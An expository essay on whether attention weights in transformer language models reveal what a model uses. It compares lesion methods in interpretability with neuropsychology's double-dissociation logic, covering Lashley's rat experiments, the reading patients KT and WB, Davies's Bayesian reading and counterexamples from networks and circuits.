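# Double dissociation and lesion logic as a test of attention weights in language models

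## Attention weights and what it means for a model to use something

Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 inside a transformer, the type of neural network used in almost all current language models. Each weight sets how much one position in a text draws from another at a particular point in the computation. People who want to know why a model gave an answer often colour the words of the prompt by these weights and assume the model relied on the brightest ones. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through brain damage, test similar claims more strictly by looking at what a patient can no longer do after losing part of the brain. Their strongest evidence is the double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task 1 and spares task 2 while another lesion does the reverse. Machine-learning researchers now damage networks in much the same way, so it makes sense to ask whether claims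 based on attention weights could be tested like this too.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gave the language model Phi-3.5-mini a summary of an American football game and asked for the length of kicker Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards, and added that he had made three, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. The researchers then made heatmaps of the summary from the weights of three attention heads, which are parallel units that each compute their own weights. The heatmaps highlighted different words, though all three came from the same model giving the same answer. Head 4 of layer 19 gave high weight to "27", "21" and "25", while head 22 of layer 6 and head 10 of layer 25 put their weight on other parts of the summary, with no obvious bearing on the question. The heatmap for head 4 is therefore not enough to show that the model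 got its answer by consulting those three numbers.

Such pictures date back to the paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues printed several in an appendix (one has many heads linking "making" to the distant words "more difficult") and suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret. Researchers outside the study of language now interpret attention this way too. In physics, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) describes attention as a natural way to see what a model focuses on and how it makes decisions. *AttnTrace* (2025), a method for tracing malicious text in a prompt, starts from a baseline that averages a token's weights over all heads, layers and output tokens and treats the average as the token's contribution to the output. *Attention Degradation,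 Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether the weights can be interpreted this way.

### Inside an attention head

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original model). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention stage moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward stage processes each position separately. Each stage adds its result to the vector at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

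The attention stage consists of several heads working side by side. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters the layer. A head multiplies it by three matrices of numbers learned in training, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_V x_i$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ by taking their dot product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. Then it computes

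$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The index $m$ runs over all positions up to and including $i$, because a model that writes from left to right masks the later ones. $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix, which brings the result back to the size of the residual stream, and $o_i$ is what the head adds there. The fraction on the left is the softmax function: it makes every score positive and forces the weights at each position to sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues write the same operation, before the multiplication by $W_O$, for all positions at once:

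$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and value vectors, and $T$ marks a transposed matrix. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_k$, and very large scores would push nearly all the weight onto one position.

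Suppose three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds the three value vectors in those proportions. On a heatmap, the first position would be bright, the second dim and the third nearly dark.

An attention edge is the link from one position to another within a head. It carries the product $\alpha_{ij} W_O v_j$, of which the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is only one factor. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head draws from (determined by $W_Q$ and $W_K$) is separable from what it moves (determined by $W_V$ and $W_O$). They also show that the heads in a layer add their outputs together, so removing one head leaves the other heads' contributions at that layer unchanged.

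### Use as counterfactual dependence

To claim that a model used a word is to claim something about a run that did not happen: with the word missing or different, the output would have changed. This relation is called counterfactual dependence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a token's influence in this way, and they measure it by the fall in the log-probability of the model's original output. For a single deleted piece of text $s$,

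$$\Delta(s) = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without } s),$$

where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the text that the model generated from it, and $p(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that the model gives to $Y$. If deleting a sentence takes the probability of an answer from 0.8 to 0.08, then $\Delta$ is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. If the probability stays put, $\Delta$ is zero.

The definition can be applied only after someone specifies both the output and the change. Suppose a model really does compare the three distances in the football summary. Deleting the "27" leaves its answer unchanged, because the shortest field goal is still 21 yards, but replacing it with 17 should change the answer to 17. Either change should make the model's second sentence, which lists all three distances, less probable. The question "did the model use the 27?" therefore has at least three answers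 here, and they don't contradict each other.

Use is also a stronger property than presence. Researchers can often train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a fact from a network's internal activity, but this does not show that the network uses the fact. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where information is present without being used. Language models encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require. In human vision, experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, yet only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Hu and colleagues write that the usual remedy is to remove or change the information and see whether what comes downstream changes as expected. Even then, researchers can know that a component matters to the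 output without knowing what operation it performs.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers keep confusing the two. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because the type of highlight would signal whether the answer was correct. But none of the highlights would show how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation.

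We therefore cannot check a heatmap by looking at it. The one from head 4 of layer 19 is plausible and the other two are not, but this only reflects which words a person would have consulted. A model with hundreds of heads will also nearly always contain a few whose weights look sensible on a given text, and those are the ones that end up in figures. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter most and testing that claim, for instance by erasing those parts. They add that a heatmap can be faithful only if we assume that the parts contribute independently of one another. That assumption is doubtful for the field-goal question, since "shortest" depends on a comparison.

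A single erasure does not settle whether a model uses its attention weights. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they rely on proxy measures, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. That seems right for attention weights, since a single verdict covering all models and inputs would be surprising.

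### Tokens, edges and heads

"Removing what the model attended to" can mean three operations. The bluntest is to delete an input token. This removes the token from every head in every layer, along with any information other positions would have taken from it, and every later token moves up one place. Measuring importance by deleting one item at a time is called leave-one-out. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) applies the same idea to whole sentences. It offers attention scores over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation, then removes the highest-scoring sentences and checks whether the predictions change.

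Cutting a single attention edge on a single input is a much finer intervention. The token stays in the text and remains available to every other head; only the term $\alpha_{ij} W_O v_j$ drops out, in one head, at one position. A researcher can do this by setting the score to minus infinity before the softmax, which is also how transformers mask later positions. Even this small lesion has side effects. In the example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, cutting the first edge this way raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 144 heads, each with 5,050 edges on a text of 100 tokens, for a total of 727,200 edges.

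The third operation removes a whole head, with all its edges, on every input. It is the closest of the three to a brain lesion because the damage is lasting, and a researcher can test the same damaged model on different tasks.

The three operations can give different results for the same word. The football answer may depend on the token "21" but hardly at all on the edge to it in layer 19, because another head also carries the number. Or the edge may matter more than the token's own content would suggest, because by layer 19 the vector at that position may hold information from neighbouring tokens. Someone who uses a heatmap to say that the model relied on the bright words is making a claim about tokens from evidence about edges, usually from one head or an average of many.

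### Why a weight resembles a brain scan

An attention head is a lasting part of the network, and its four matrices stay the same from one text to the next. The model computes new attention weights for each text, and they exist only while it processes that text. In this respect a weight is more like a brain scan taken during one performance of a task than like a brain region.

A brain region may be active during a task because the task needs it or because its activity happens to coincide with the task. *Metabolic lesion-deficit mapping of human cognition* points out that correlational imaging cannot tell these apart. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) explains that studies relating the site of brain damage to the resulting impairments can identify regions that are necessary for a function and not just involved in it. *Interpreting Transformers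 Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) makes the same distinction between observing a transformer by visualizing its attention weights and intervening on it by removing heads.

The comparison between attention heatmaps and brain scans breaks down in one respect, because attention weights can be measured directly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, the most common kind of functional brain scan, detects changes in blood flow, volume and oxygenation, which *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes as an indirect measure of neural activity. Researchers can read an attention weight exactly, and the model multiplies by that number in its computation. A large attention weight is therefore better evidence of activity in the model than a bright patch on a scan is of activity in the cortex, but it does not show whether the output depended on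 that activity.

Lesions can test the claim that attention weights show what a model uses, but only through a prediction. If the claim is true, cutting a heavy edge should change the output more than cutting a light one, and removing a head should do the most harm on texts where its heavy edges lead to words that the task needs. This prediction is worth testing because it could easily fail. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) relies on a similar prediction for images: if a region strongly influences a stretch of generated text, blocking attention to that region should substantially change the output.

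Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave each attention head a coefficient and fitted the coefficients so that the weighted sum of attention weights predicted the effect of deleting random parts of the input. On new texts, the fitted scores did about as well as methods that run many deletions for each text, even where a plain average over heads was quite inaccurate. Attention weights therefore carry information about what a model uses, but the researchers needed lesions to the input to learn which heads were informative.

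A head's attention weights might predict the effect of deleting a word because the head's edges carry that word's information to the output, or because the weights rise and fall with another head that carries it. Neuropsychologists face a similar ambiguity when two abilities tend to fail together, and their main tool for distinguishing such abilities is the double dissociation. Suppose a researcher uses attention weights to pick a set of edges or heads for each of two tasks, and removing each set damages its own task but spares the other. Would that show that the weights indicate what the model uses?

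## How neuropsychology infers function from damage

Neuropsychologists have argued over how to infer function from damage since 1955, when the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double dissociation. Teuber began with the finding that damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Martin Davies separates two questions Teuber raised about inferring from this finding that visual discrimination is the function of the temporal lobes. The localisation question is whether the temporal lobes, and no other areas, take part in visual discrimination. The dedication question is whether the temporal lobes take part only in visual discrimination.

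The two questions call for different experiments. A researcher tests localisation by checking whether visual discrimination survives damage elsewhere in the brain, and tests dedication by checking whether temporal-lobe damage impairs other tasks. The claim that a set of attention heads handles a task also conflates these two questions.

### Lashley's rats

Teuber was responding in part to Karl Lashley, an American psychologist who doubted that the brain divides neatly into specialised areas. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes how Lashley trained many white rats on mazes and other tasks and systematically varied which parts of the brain he destroyed. His results seemed to refute the idea that the brain keeps a memory in one place.

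Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, compared how brain damage affected two habits in rats. Rats that had learned to discriminate between levels of brightness lost the habit only after damage to the area striata, the part of the cortex that handles vision. Rats that had learned a maze also lost that habit after damage to the area striata, but they lost it just as badly after damage to any other area of the same size. Lashley showed that loss of sight did not explain why damage to the area striata affected the maze habit. Rats that he blinded after training still ran the maze, and rats that had been blind throughout training lost the habit when he destroyed their area striata.

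So brightness discrimination was localised in the area striata even though that area was not dedicated to it, which shows that answering one of Teuber's questions does not settle the other.

The name of the "brightness discrimination" task was a poor guide to what the damaged rats had lost. Other tests showed that they could still see differences in brightness. They had lost the learned link between brightness and what to do in the training box, and the amount of practice they needed to relearn it was closely proportional to the size of the lesion.

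Another of Lashley's findings made it harder to tell whether tissue was dedicated to one function. Destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed its memory of a complex maze, but lesions of up to 50% left its memory of a simpler maze intact. A researcher who removed 30% of the cortex and tested both mazes would therefore find the complex habit disturbed and the simple one preserved, and might conclude that the missing tissue specialised in complex mazes. Lashley argued that the same tissue served both habits and that the complex one was more fragile. The comparison is loose, since he was comparing his own rats with another researcher's and had no extensive series of tests with different mazes. He cited similar evidence from monkeys that had learned to open several simple puzzle boxes and one box that combined all the simple boxes' latches. After losing their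 frontal or parietal lobes, they could still open the simple boxes but not the combined one.

### Why one patient is not enough

Teuber applied the same reasoning to the temporal lobes. Suppose that patients with temporal-lobe damage do badly at telling objects apart by sight but normally at telling them apart by touch. This single dissociation doesn't show that the temporal lobes specialise in vision, because they might serve both senses, with vision being more vulnerable. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, whom Davies quotes, gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. The patient has probably not lost a special system for rare words, because rare words are harder to read.

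Teuber's remedy was the double dissociation, which adds a second patient with the reverse pattern. Patient A performs normally on touch and poorly on vision, while patient B, whose lesion must be in a different place, does the opposite. If touch were merely more resistant to damage than vision, any damage severe enough to impair touch should also have impaired vision. Patient B's vision is intact, so a difference in resistance cannot fully explain patient A's results.

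Patient B also helps locate the area needed for vision, because B's normal vision suggests that this area does not extend as far as B's lesion. By the same reasoning, the other patient's normal touch suggests that the area needed for touch does not extend as far as that patient's lesion.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof, credited to Schmidt and Biafora, of what the reverse pattern excludes. Suppose that both tasks depend on a single quantity $r$, such as the amount of working tissue, and that more of it never makes anyone worse. Then the scores on the two tasks are $f(r)$ and $g(r)$, where neither function ever falls as $r$ rises. Now compare the patients on each task:

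$$f(r_A) > f(r_B) \;\Rightarrow\; r_A > r_B, \qquad g(r_B) > g(r_A) \;\Rightarrow\; r_B > r_A .$$

Patient A would need to have both more and less of $r$ than patient B, which is impossible. The proof requires A to score higher than B on one task and lower on the other. Comparing each patient's own two scores is a weaker test, because different amounts of damage to one shared resource can then look like a double dissociation. Shallice called this a resource artefact.

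The proof excludes only theories in which a single quantity affects both tasks in the same direction. It does not establish what the two or more quantities are, or whether each belongs to a separate part of the brain.

### Two patients who lost different kinds of reading

The best-known quantified case comes from reading aloud. English has regular words, whose spelling follows the usual rules, and irregular words, whose spelling does not. Psychologists also test people on non-words, which are invented but pronounceable. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* compares two patients with brain damage. KT read 100% of regular words and non-words but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words.

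Difficulty could explain either patient's results alone. KT may have struggled because irregular words are harder than regular ones, and WB because unfamiliar strings are harder than familiar words. But difficulty cannot easily explain both patients' results, because KT did far better than WB on non-words, and WB did far better than KT on irregular words if WB's 90% roughly holds for those too. By the proof above, no single quantity of "reading ability" can produce this crossover.

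The two-route account of reading explains the pattern by giving readers two ways to get from print to sound. On the lexical route, the reader recognises a whole word and retrieves its stored pronunciation. On the non-lexical route, the reader builds a pronunciation from general rules that link letters to sounds. Davies illustrates the difference with the regular word MINT, the irregular word PINT and the non-word SLINT. Either route gives the right answer for MINT. The rules would make PINT rhyme with MINT, so PINT needs the lexical route. SLINT has no stored pronunciation, so only the rules can produce one. The account then predicts what a reader with only one route would say:

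| Reader | MINT | PINT | SLINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes working | correct | correct | correct |
| Lexical route lost | correct | rhymes with MINT | correct |
| Non-lexical route lost | correct | correct | no pronunciation |

KT reads like someone without a lexical route, a pattern neuropsychologists call surface dyslexia. WB reads like someone without a non-lexical route, a pattern they call phonological dyslexia.

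The kinds of mistakes patients make also support this account. In *Surface dyslexia*, Coltheart, Masterson and colleagues describe two patients who often misread irregular words by following regular pronunciation rules, so that "broad" became "brode" and "steak" became "steek". The patients also confused words that sound alike, taking "soar" for a cutting tool and "route" for part of a tree. We would expect these errors from readers who sound a word out and get its meaning from the sound, but a general loss of reading ability would give no reason to expect them.

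But neither KT nor WB fits the table perfectly. Without any lexical route, KT should have failed nearly all the irregular words instead of about half, and the loss of the non-lexical route does not explain why WB misread one real word in ten. Supporters of the account can reply that the damage was partial or also affected the other route. The model in *DRC* (2001) is a working computer version of the two-route account, and many of the variables that affect how quickly people read affect it in the same way. Davies reports that researchers can adjust its settings to reproduce the scores of real patients. They can also easily make it produce the pure cases in the table, which no real patient has shown.

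Max Coltheart, one of the model's developers, does not count the missing pure cases against it. Whether an injury can destroy one route and spare the other depends on how the routes are laid out in the brain, which the model does not specify. His argument is reasonable, but it means that the two-route account allows double dissociations without strictly predicting them. Bullinaria adds that the same scores could come from components in series, one feeding the next, instead of two parallel routes. The cases of KT and WB are therefore better evidence that reading has separable parts than that those parts connect in any particular way.

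Memory provides a second example. The leading theory in the 1960s held that information must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. A patient known as HM could not commit new events to long-term memory after surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. This fitted the theory, since HM might have lost only the later stage. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice studied KF, who had damage to the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. When KF heard two digits he could recall only the first, yet he scored normally on a standard test of learning new material. Shallice recalled telling Warrington, when he first heard of the case, that it was "theoretically impossible". Researchers came to favour theories in which spoken material can enter long-term memory without passing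 through its short-term store.

The old theory was compatible with HM's single dissociation but not with KF's. How strong a dissociation is as evidence therefore depends on which theory is being tested.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full for KT and WB, the inference runs as follows.

1. KT reads non-words normally but fails about half of all irregular words. WB reads most real words but no non-words.
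2. Before their injuries, KT and WB read with the same components, connected in the same way (universality).
3. The injuries removed or weakened some components, added none, and left the others working as before (subtractivity).
4. The normal reading system is made of somewhat independent components, and an injury can damage one while sparing another (modularity).
5. The best explanation of the two patterns is that normal reading includes a component that irregular words need and non-words do not, and another that non-words need and irregular words do not.

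Universality lets researchers combine two patients into one argument. Without it, KT might always have been an unusual reader who sounded everything out, and the comparison with WB would reveal nothing about readers in general. The assumption allows people to differ in how well a component works, but not in which components they have. (A researcher who lesions two copies of the same trained network gets universality for free.)

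The assumption covers only healthy brains, since no two injuries are alike. This is why cognitive neuropsychologists often study patients one at a time. Alfonso Caramazza, who set out several of these assumptions in the 1980s, argued that averaging patients with different damage produces "meaningless entities". For example, averaging KT's and WB's scores would give 50% on non-words and about 68% on irregular words, which describes a reader who is mediocre at both and resembles neither patient.

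Researchers treat what a patient can still do as the work of normal components by assuming that brain damage adds no new ones. Coltheart calls this assumption subtractivity, and Caramazza called it transparency. If WB's brain had developed a new mechanism for recognising words after the injury, WB's score of 90% would be evidence about recovery, not normal reading.

Patients do find workarounds, but these need not break the assumption. Someone who has lost the non-lexical route might read SLINT by thinking of MINT and changing the start, which would be a new use of old components. The correct answer would still mislead a researcher by hiding the loss. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) goes further and suggests that a double dissociation may itself result from reorganisation, in which compensating for damage makes performance worse elsewhere. If that happens often, researchers need to know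 how a patient's abilities changed after the injury as well as the final scores.

Modularity is a weaker claim than it sounds. Davies compares it to a modular stereo system, in which each unit makes a somewhat independent contribution. Many readers associate the word with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains that his modules have many further properties, including innate specification and hard wiring. The argument from KT and WB doesn't depend on any of these, and it could hardly depend on innateness, since people have to learn to read.

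The argument works only if the components are physically separable. Coltheart points out that a mind could have distinct components whose tissue was so intermingled that almost any injury would damage them all. Patients would then never show the dissociations that would reveal those components. Failing to find a double dissociation is therefore weak evidence that two tasks rely on all the same components.

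Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, stated these assumptions formally. He represented a theory of the mind as a directed graph, in which points stand for components and arrows for the flow of information. He assumed that all healthy people have the same graph, and that each patient's graph is the healthy one with some points or arrows deleted. A patient fails a task if any path that the task needs is missing. Glymour then asked which features of the healthy graph researchers could work out, by any method, from records of which tasks each person can and cannot do.

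Glymour also assumed that every possible way of damaging the graph will eventually appear in some patient. This is a strong assumption, because strokes and head wounds do not affect all parts of the brain equally often, and some informative patients may never appear. He acknowledged that other parts of his set-up were unrealistic, including the all-or-nothing scoring of abilities and the absence of feedback between components.

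### Proof or best explanation

Even if we grant all the assumptions, the last step in the argument about KT and WB is not a deduction. Teuber obscured this by calling a double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof". In 2009, the critics Karalyn Patterson and David Plaut wrote that traditional cognitive neuropsychology rests on the belief that dissociations can reveal the organisation of the mind unequivocally. If the field did rely on a rule that any double dissociation implies separate components, a single counterexample would refute that rule.

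Davies agrees that such a rule would be invalid but denies that the field depends on one. In any science, an explanatory theory goes beyond its evidence, so the evidence never entails it. Psychologists infer mental processes from reaction times without supposing that the data entail their conclusions. Davies notes that some papers have titles such as "Why double dissociations don't mean much", but none has an equivalent title about reaction times.

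Lawrence Weiskrantz, another neuropsychologist, had already acknowledged "the logical insufficiency of double dissociation for drawing an inference" in 1968. In 1989 he called it "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

Davies's defence is a little generous as history. Teuber wrote of proof, and Shallice complained in 1988 that researchers had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate systems "illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference", so some practitioners evidently relied on something like the rule. But Davies's account of how the inference should work does not depend on what those practitioners believed.

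On that account, a double dissociation supports separate components by inference to the best explanation. Davies takes the details from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Researchers first list the explanations worth taking seriously, then choose among them by asking how probable each is on all the evidence and how much understanding it would provide if true. When theories of the mind were diagrams of boxes and arrows, the list for a double dissociation often had one entry, because a diagram in which the two tasks shared every box could not explain the result, even in outline, as one with separate boxes could. The inference to separate components therefore looked almost automatic.

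This reading also makes the demands on the evidence more modest. Glymour wanted to know when a method is guaranteed to find the true architecture. Davies asks only that patients' scores should shift the balance between competing theories, and for this he uses Bayes' theorem. Let $T_1$ be the theory that one system performs both tasks, $T_2$ the theory that each task has its own system, and $DD$ the discovery of a double dissociation. Then

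$$\frac{\Pr(T_2 \mid DD)}{\Pr(T_1 \mid DD)} = \frac{\Pr(DD \mid T_2)}{\Pr(DD \mid T_1)} \times \frac{\Pr(T_2)}{\Pr(T_1)} .$$

The last fraction compares the probabilities of the two theories before the discovery. The fraction before it, the likelihood ratio, is how much more probable the double dissociation is if there are two systems than if there is one. A ratio of 25 is strong evidence for two systems. But if everything else researchers knew had favoured a single system by 100 to 1, they should still favour it afterwards, by 4 to 1.

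### What the site of the lesion adds

Teuber's definition requires the two patients to have lesions in different places. Philip Corsi's *Human Memory and the Medial Temporal Region of the Brain* reports a study that meets this requirement. Corsi gave two learning tasks of identical design to patients who had had tissue surgically removed from one temporal lobe. Patients with left-sided lesions did poorly on the verbal task and normally on the non-verbal one, and patients with right-sided lesions showed the opposite pattern. The tasks differed only in the material to be learned, so it is hard to attribute the result to anything else about them.

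Cognitive neuropsychologists later adopted a definition that drops the requirement and uses only the scores. The comparison of KT with WB fits this definition, since it doesn't depend on where their injuries were. The definition changed because the subject changed. As Coltheart put it, cognitive neuropsychology "is about the mind, while neuropsychology is about the brain". He has argued that no facts about brain activity could confirm or refute a theory of how the mind processes information, because such theories make no claims about the brain.

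Davies replies that a theory of the mind does not predict a double dissociation by itself either. It needs the added assumption that injuries can damage one component without the other, which is already an assumption about the brain. Once researchers accept that assumption, they have no good reason to ignore where the injuries are.

He shows how much the location can matter with an imaginary brain that has only two places, L and R. If there is one system for both tasks, it is spread across the whole brain, as Lashley believed of the maze habit. If there are two systems, it is equally likely that both are spread out or that one is in L and the other in R. Davies then makes up a probability that two patients will show a double dissociation in each situation:

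| | One system | Two systems, both spread out | Two systems, in separate places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions in different places | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Lesions in the same place | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

Suppose that nobody knows where the lesions are and that both possibilities are equally likely. The probability of a double dissociation given two systems is the average of the four numbers in the last two columns, 0.0255. Given one system it is 0.001, so the likelihood ratio is 25.5. Now suppose that scans show the lesions to be in different places. Only the top row still applies, so the probability given two systems rises to 0.0505 and the ratio to 50.5, which makes the evidence for two systems about twice as strong.

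The gain depends on both patients having had the same layout. If the system located in L in one patient were equally likely to be in L or R in the other, scans showing damage at different sites would add no evidence, and the ratio would stay at 25.5. Teuber's version of the inference therefore assumes universality of anatomy as well as of the mind. Davies considers this assumption very plausible for human brains.

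The 0.001 in the first column matters even more. It is the assumed probability that damage to a single system produces a double dissociation, and Davies chose it only for illustration. If such damage produced a double dissociation in one in 50 pairs of patients instead of one in 1,000, and the other numbers stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 25.5 to about 1.3, and the double dissociation would barely favour two systems.

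## How a double dissociation can arise without separate parts

Critics of the double dissociation have found single systems that produce one when damaged: electronic circuits, small neural networks and a games processor. These examples undermine different steps of the argument about KT and WB, and a few satisfy all of its premises.

### One resource and two curves

The resource artefact needs only one shared resource, such as the amount of working tissue in one region. Let $r$ be the fraction that remains after an injury. Suppose that performance on task 1 falls in proportion to the damage, while task 2 tolerates mild damage and then collapses:

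$$f(r) = r, \qquad g(r) = \frac{r^3}{r^3 + (1-r)^3}.$$

| Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 70% (patient A) | 70% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% (patient B) | 30% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |

Patient A does much better on task 2 than on task 1, and patient B shows the reverse. In two separate case reports, they would look like opposite dissociations. Bullinaria calls this pattern a weak double dissociation and warns against inferring separate modules from it. Universality and subtractivity both hold here, since the patients started out alike and the injuries only took something away, but the assumption of modularity is false.

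A beats B on both tasks, which reveals the artefact. The pair therefore fails the strict test, which requires a crossover, with each patient beating the other on one task. A single resource cannot produce a crossover if having more of it never hurts. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) illustrates the difference with running and walking. Running demands more of the same legs and lungs, so many people can walk but hardly run, and presumably nobody can run but not walk.

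### A quantity that helps one task and hurts the other

Increasing some quantities, though, helps one task and hurts another. In one kind of memory test, people must accept words they have seen before and reject new ones. Someone who says yes to almost everything will score well on old words and badly on new ones, and someone who says no to almost everything will do the reverse. These two people pass the strict test, yet they may differ only in how readily they say yes. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out more generally that a theorist can posit a single process that mimics even a double dissociation.

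They proposed looking for a different pattern, the reversed association, which requires at least three patients. Suppose the first scores 80% on old words and 40% on new ones, the second scores 40% and 80%, and the third scores 30% on both. From the first patient to the second, one score falls and the other rises. From the third to the first, both rise. A single quantity that always helps one task and hurts the other could explain only the first comparison, and one that helps both could explain only the second. At least two quantities must therefore differ among the patients.

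This reasoning still assumes that a quantity's effect on a task never changes direction. Psychologists can plot scores on one task against scores on the other and check whether a single curve that only rises, or only falls, fits all the points. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) uses this method, called state-trace analysis, to test for multiple processes.

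Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, designed a neural network in which one quantity works in opposite directions. The network draws loops and spirals by computing each number in a sequence from the two before it:

$$x_{n+1} = \lambda\, x_n (1 - x_{n-1}).$$

Plotting each number against the previous one gives a spiral if $\lambda$ is below 2 and a loop if it is above 2. Suppose the network uses 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that removes mainly excitatory connections weakens the feedback, which has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by, say, 0.95. The loop setting drops to about 1.95, so the network draws a spiral when it should draw a loop, but it can still draw spirals. Damage that removes mainly inhibitory connections can strengthen the feedback. If it multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.05, the spiral setting rises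 to about 2.05, and the network can no longer draw spirals but can still draw loops.

No part of this network is dedicated to either drawing, so the assumption of modularity is false here. The assumption of subtractivity is also doubtful, because a lesion that only removes connections can leave the network with more feedback than it had before.

Tim Shallice had set two conditions for a convincing counterexample: no single neuron should have much influence on the output, and the lesion should not depend on an elaborate rule for choosing which neurons to remove. Ganis and Chater spread the computation over many units to meet both. Earlier demonstrations had failed the first condition. In one by Wood, the network stored two patterns that differed at only two units, and removing either unit damaged the memory of one pattern. The network that draws loops and spirals avoids this problem, but its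 two settings are very close to the point where one drawing turns into the other. Ganis and Chater concede that one such system does not show that a large class of neurally plausible systems would behave the same way.

### Tasks that share their machinery

Chater and Ganis also tried the inference on a circuit they understood completely, a flip-flop, which stores a single bit in a computer's memory registers. They gave it two tasks, with a control signal to switch between them. In repetition, the circuit outputs each letter, "a" or "b", as it arrives. In rehearsal, it keeps outputting the letter it received at a certain moment and ignores later ones. The researchers damaged the wires and gates one at a time. Five lesions abolished repetition alone, nine abolished rehearsal alone and 16 abolished both.

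The circuit has seven logic gates in two rough groups, and each group takes part in both repetition and rehearsal. The gates on the input side let a letter in only while the control signal is on, and those on the output side form a loop that holds the last letter. A neuropsychologist who saw only the lesion results might infer separate parts for repetition and rehearsal and a switch that chooses between them, though the circuit has no such parts. Damage to the supposed switch would then explain why many of the 16 lesions abolished both tasks.

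Two kinds of damage to a single gate can even produce both halves of the double dissociation. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. One of the two AND gates in the flip-flop switches the output from "b" back to "a" when an "a" arrives and the control signal is on. If damage fixes this gate's output at 0, the circuit gets stuck on "b" after the first "b". This ruins repetition but, by Chater and Ganis's scoring, spares rehearsal. If damage makes the gate ignore the control signal, repetition is normal, but during rehearsal the next "a" overwrites the stored letter. With either kind of damage, the gate still gives the right output for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so the two are equally severe by that measure.

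Chater and Ganis conclude that researchers are wrong to treat each component's condition as a single number, the amount of resource it has left. This is a problem for subtractivity, because a gate that ignores one of its inputs is doing a different job rather than doing the same job less well. After two of the lesions, the circuit produced an endless "ababab" during rehearsal, and after one of these it also swapped the letters in repetition, so that "aabab" came out as "bbaba". The box diagram gave no reason to expect either mistake, which was a hint that the diagram was wrong.

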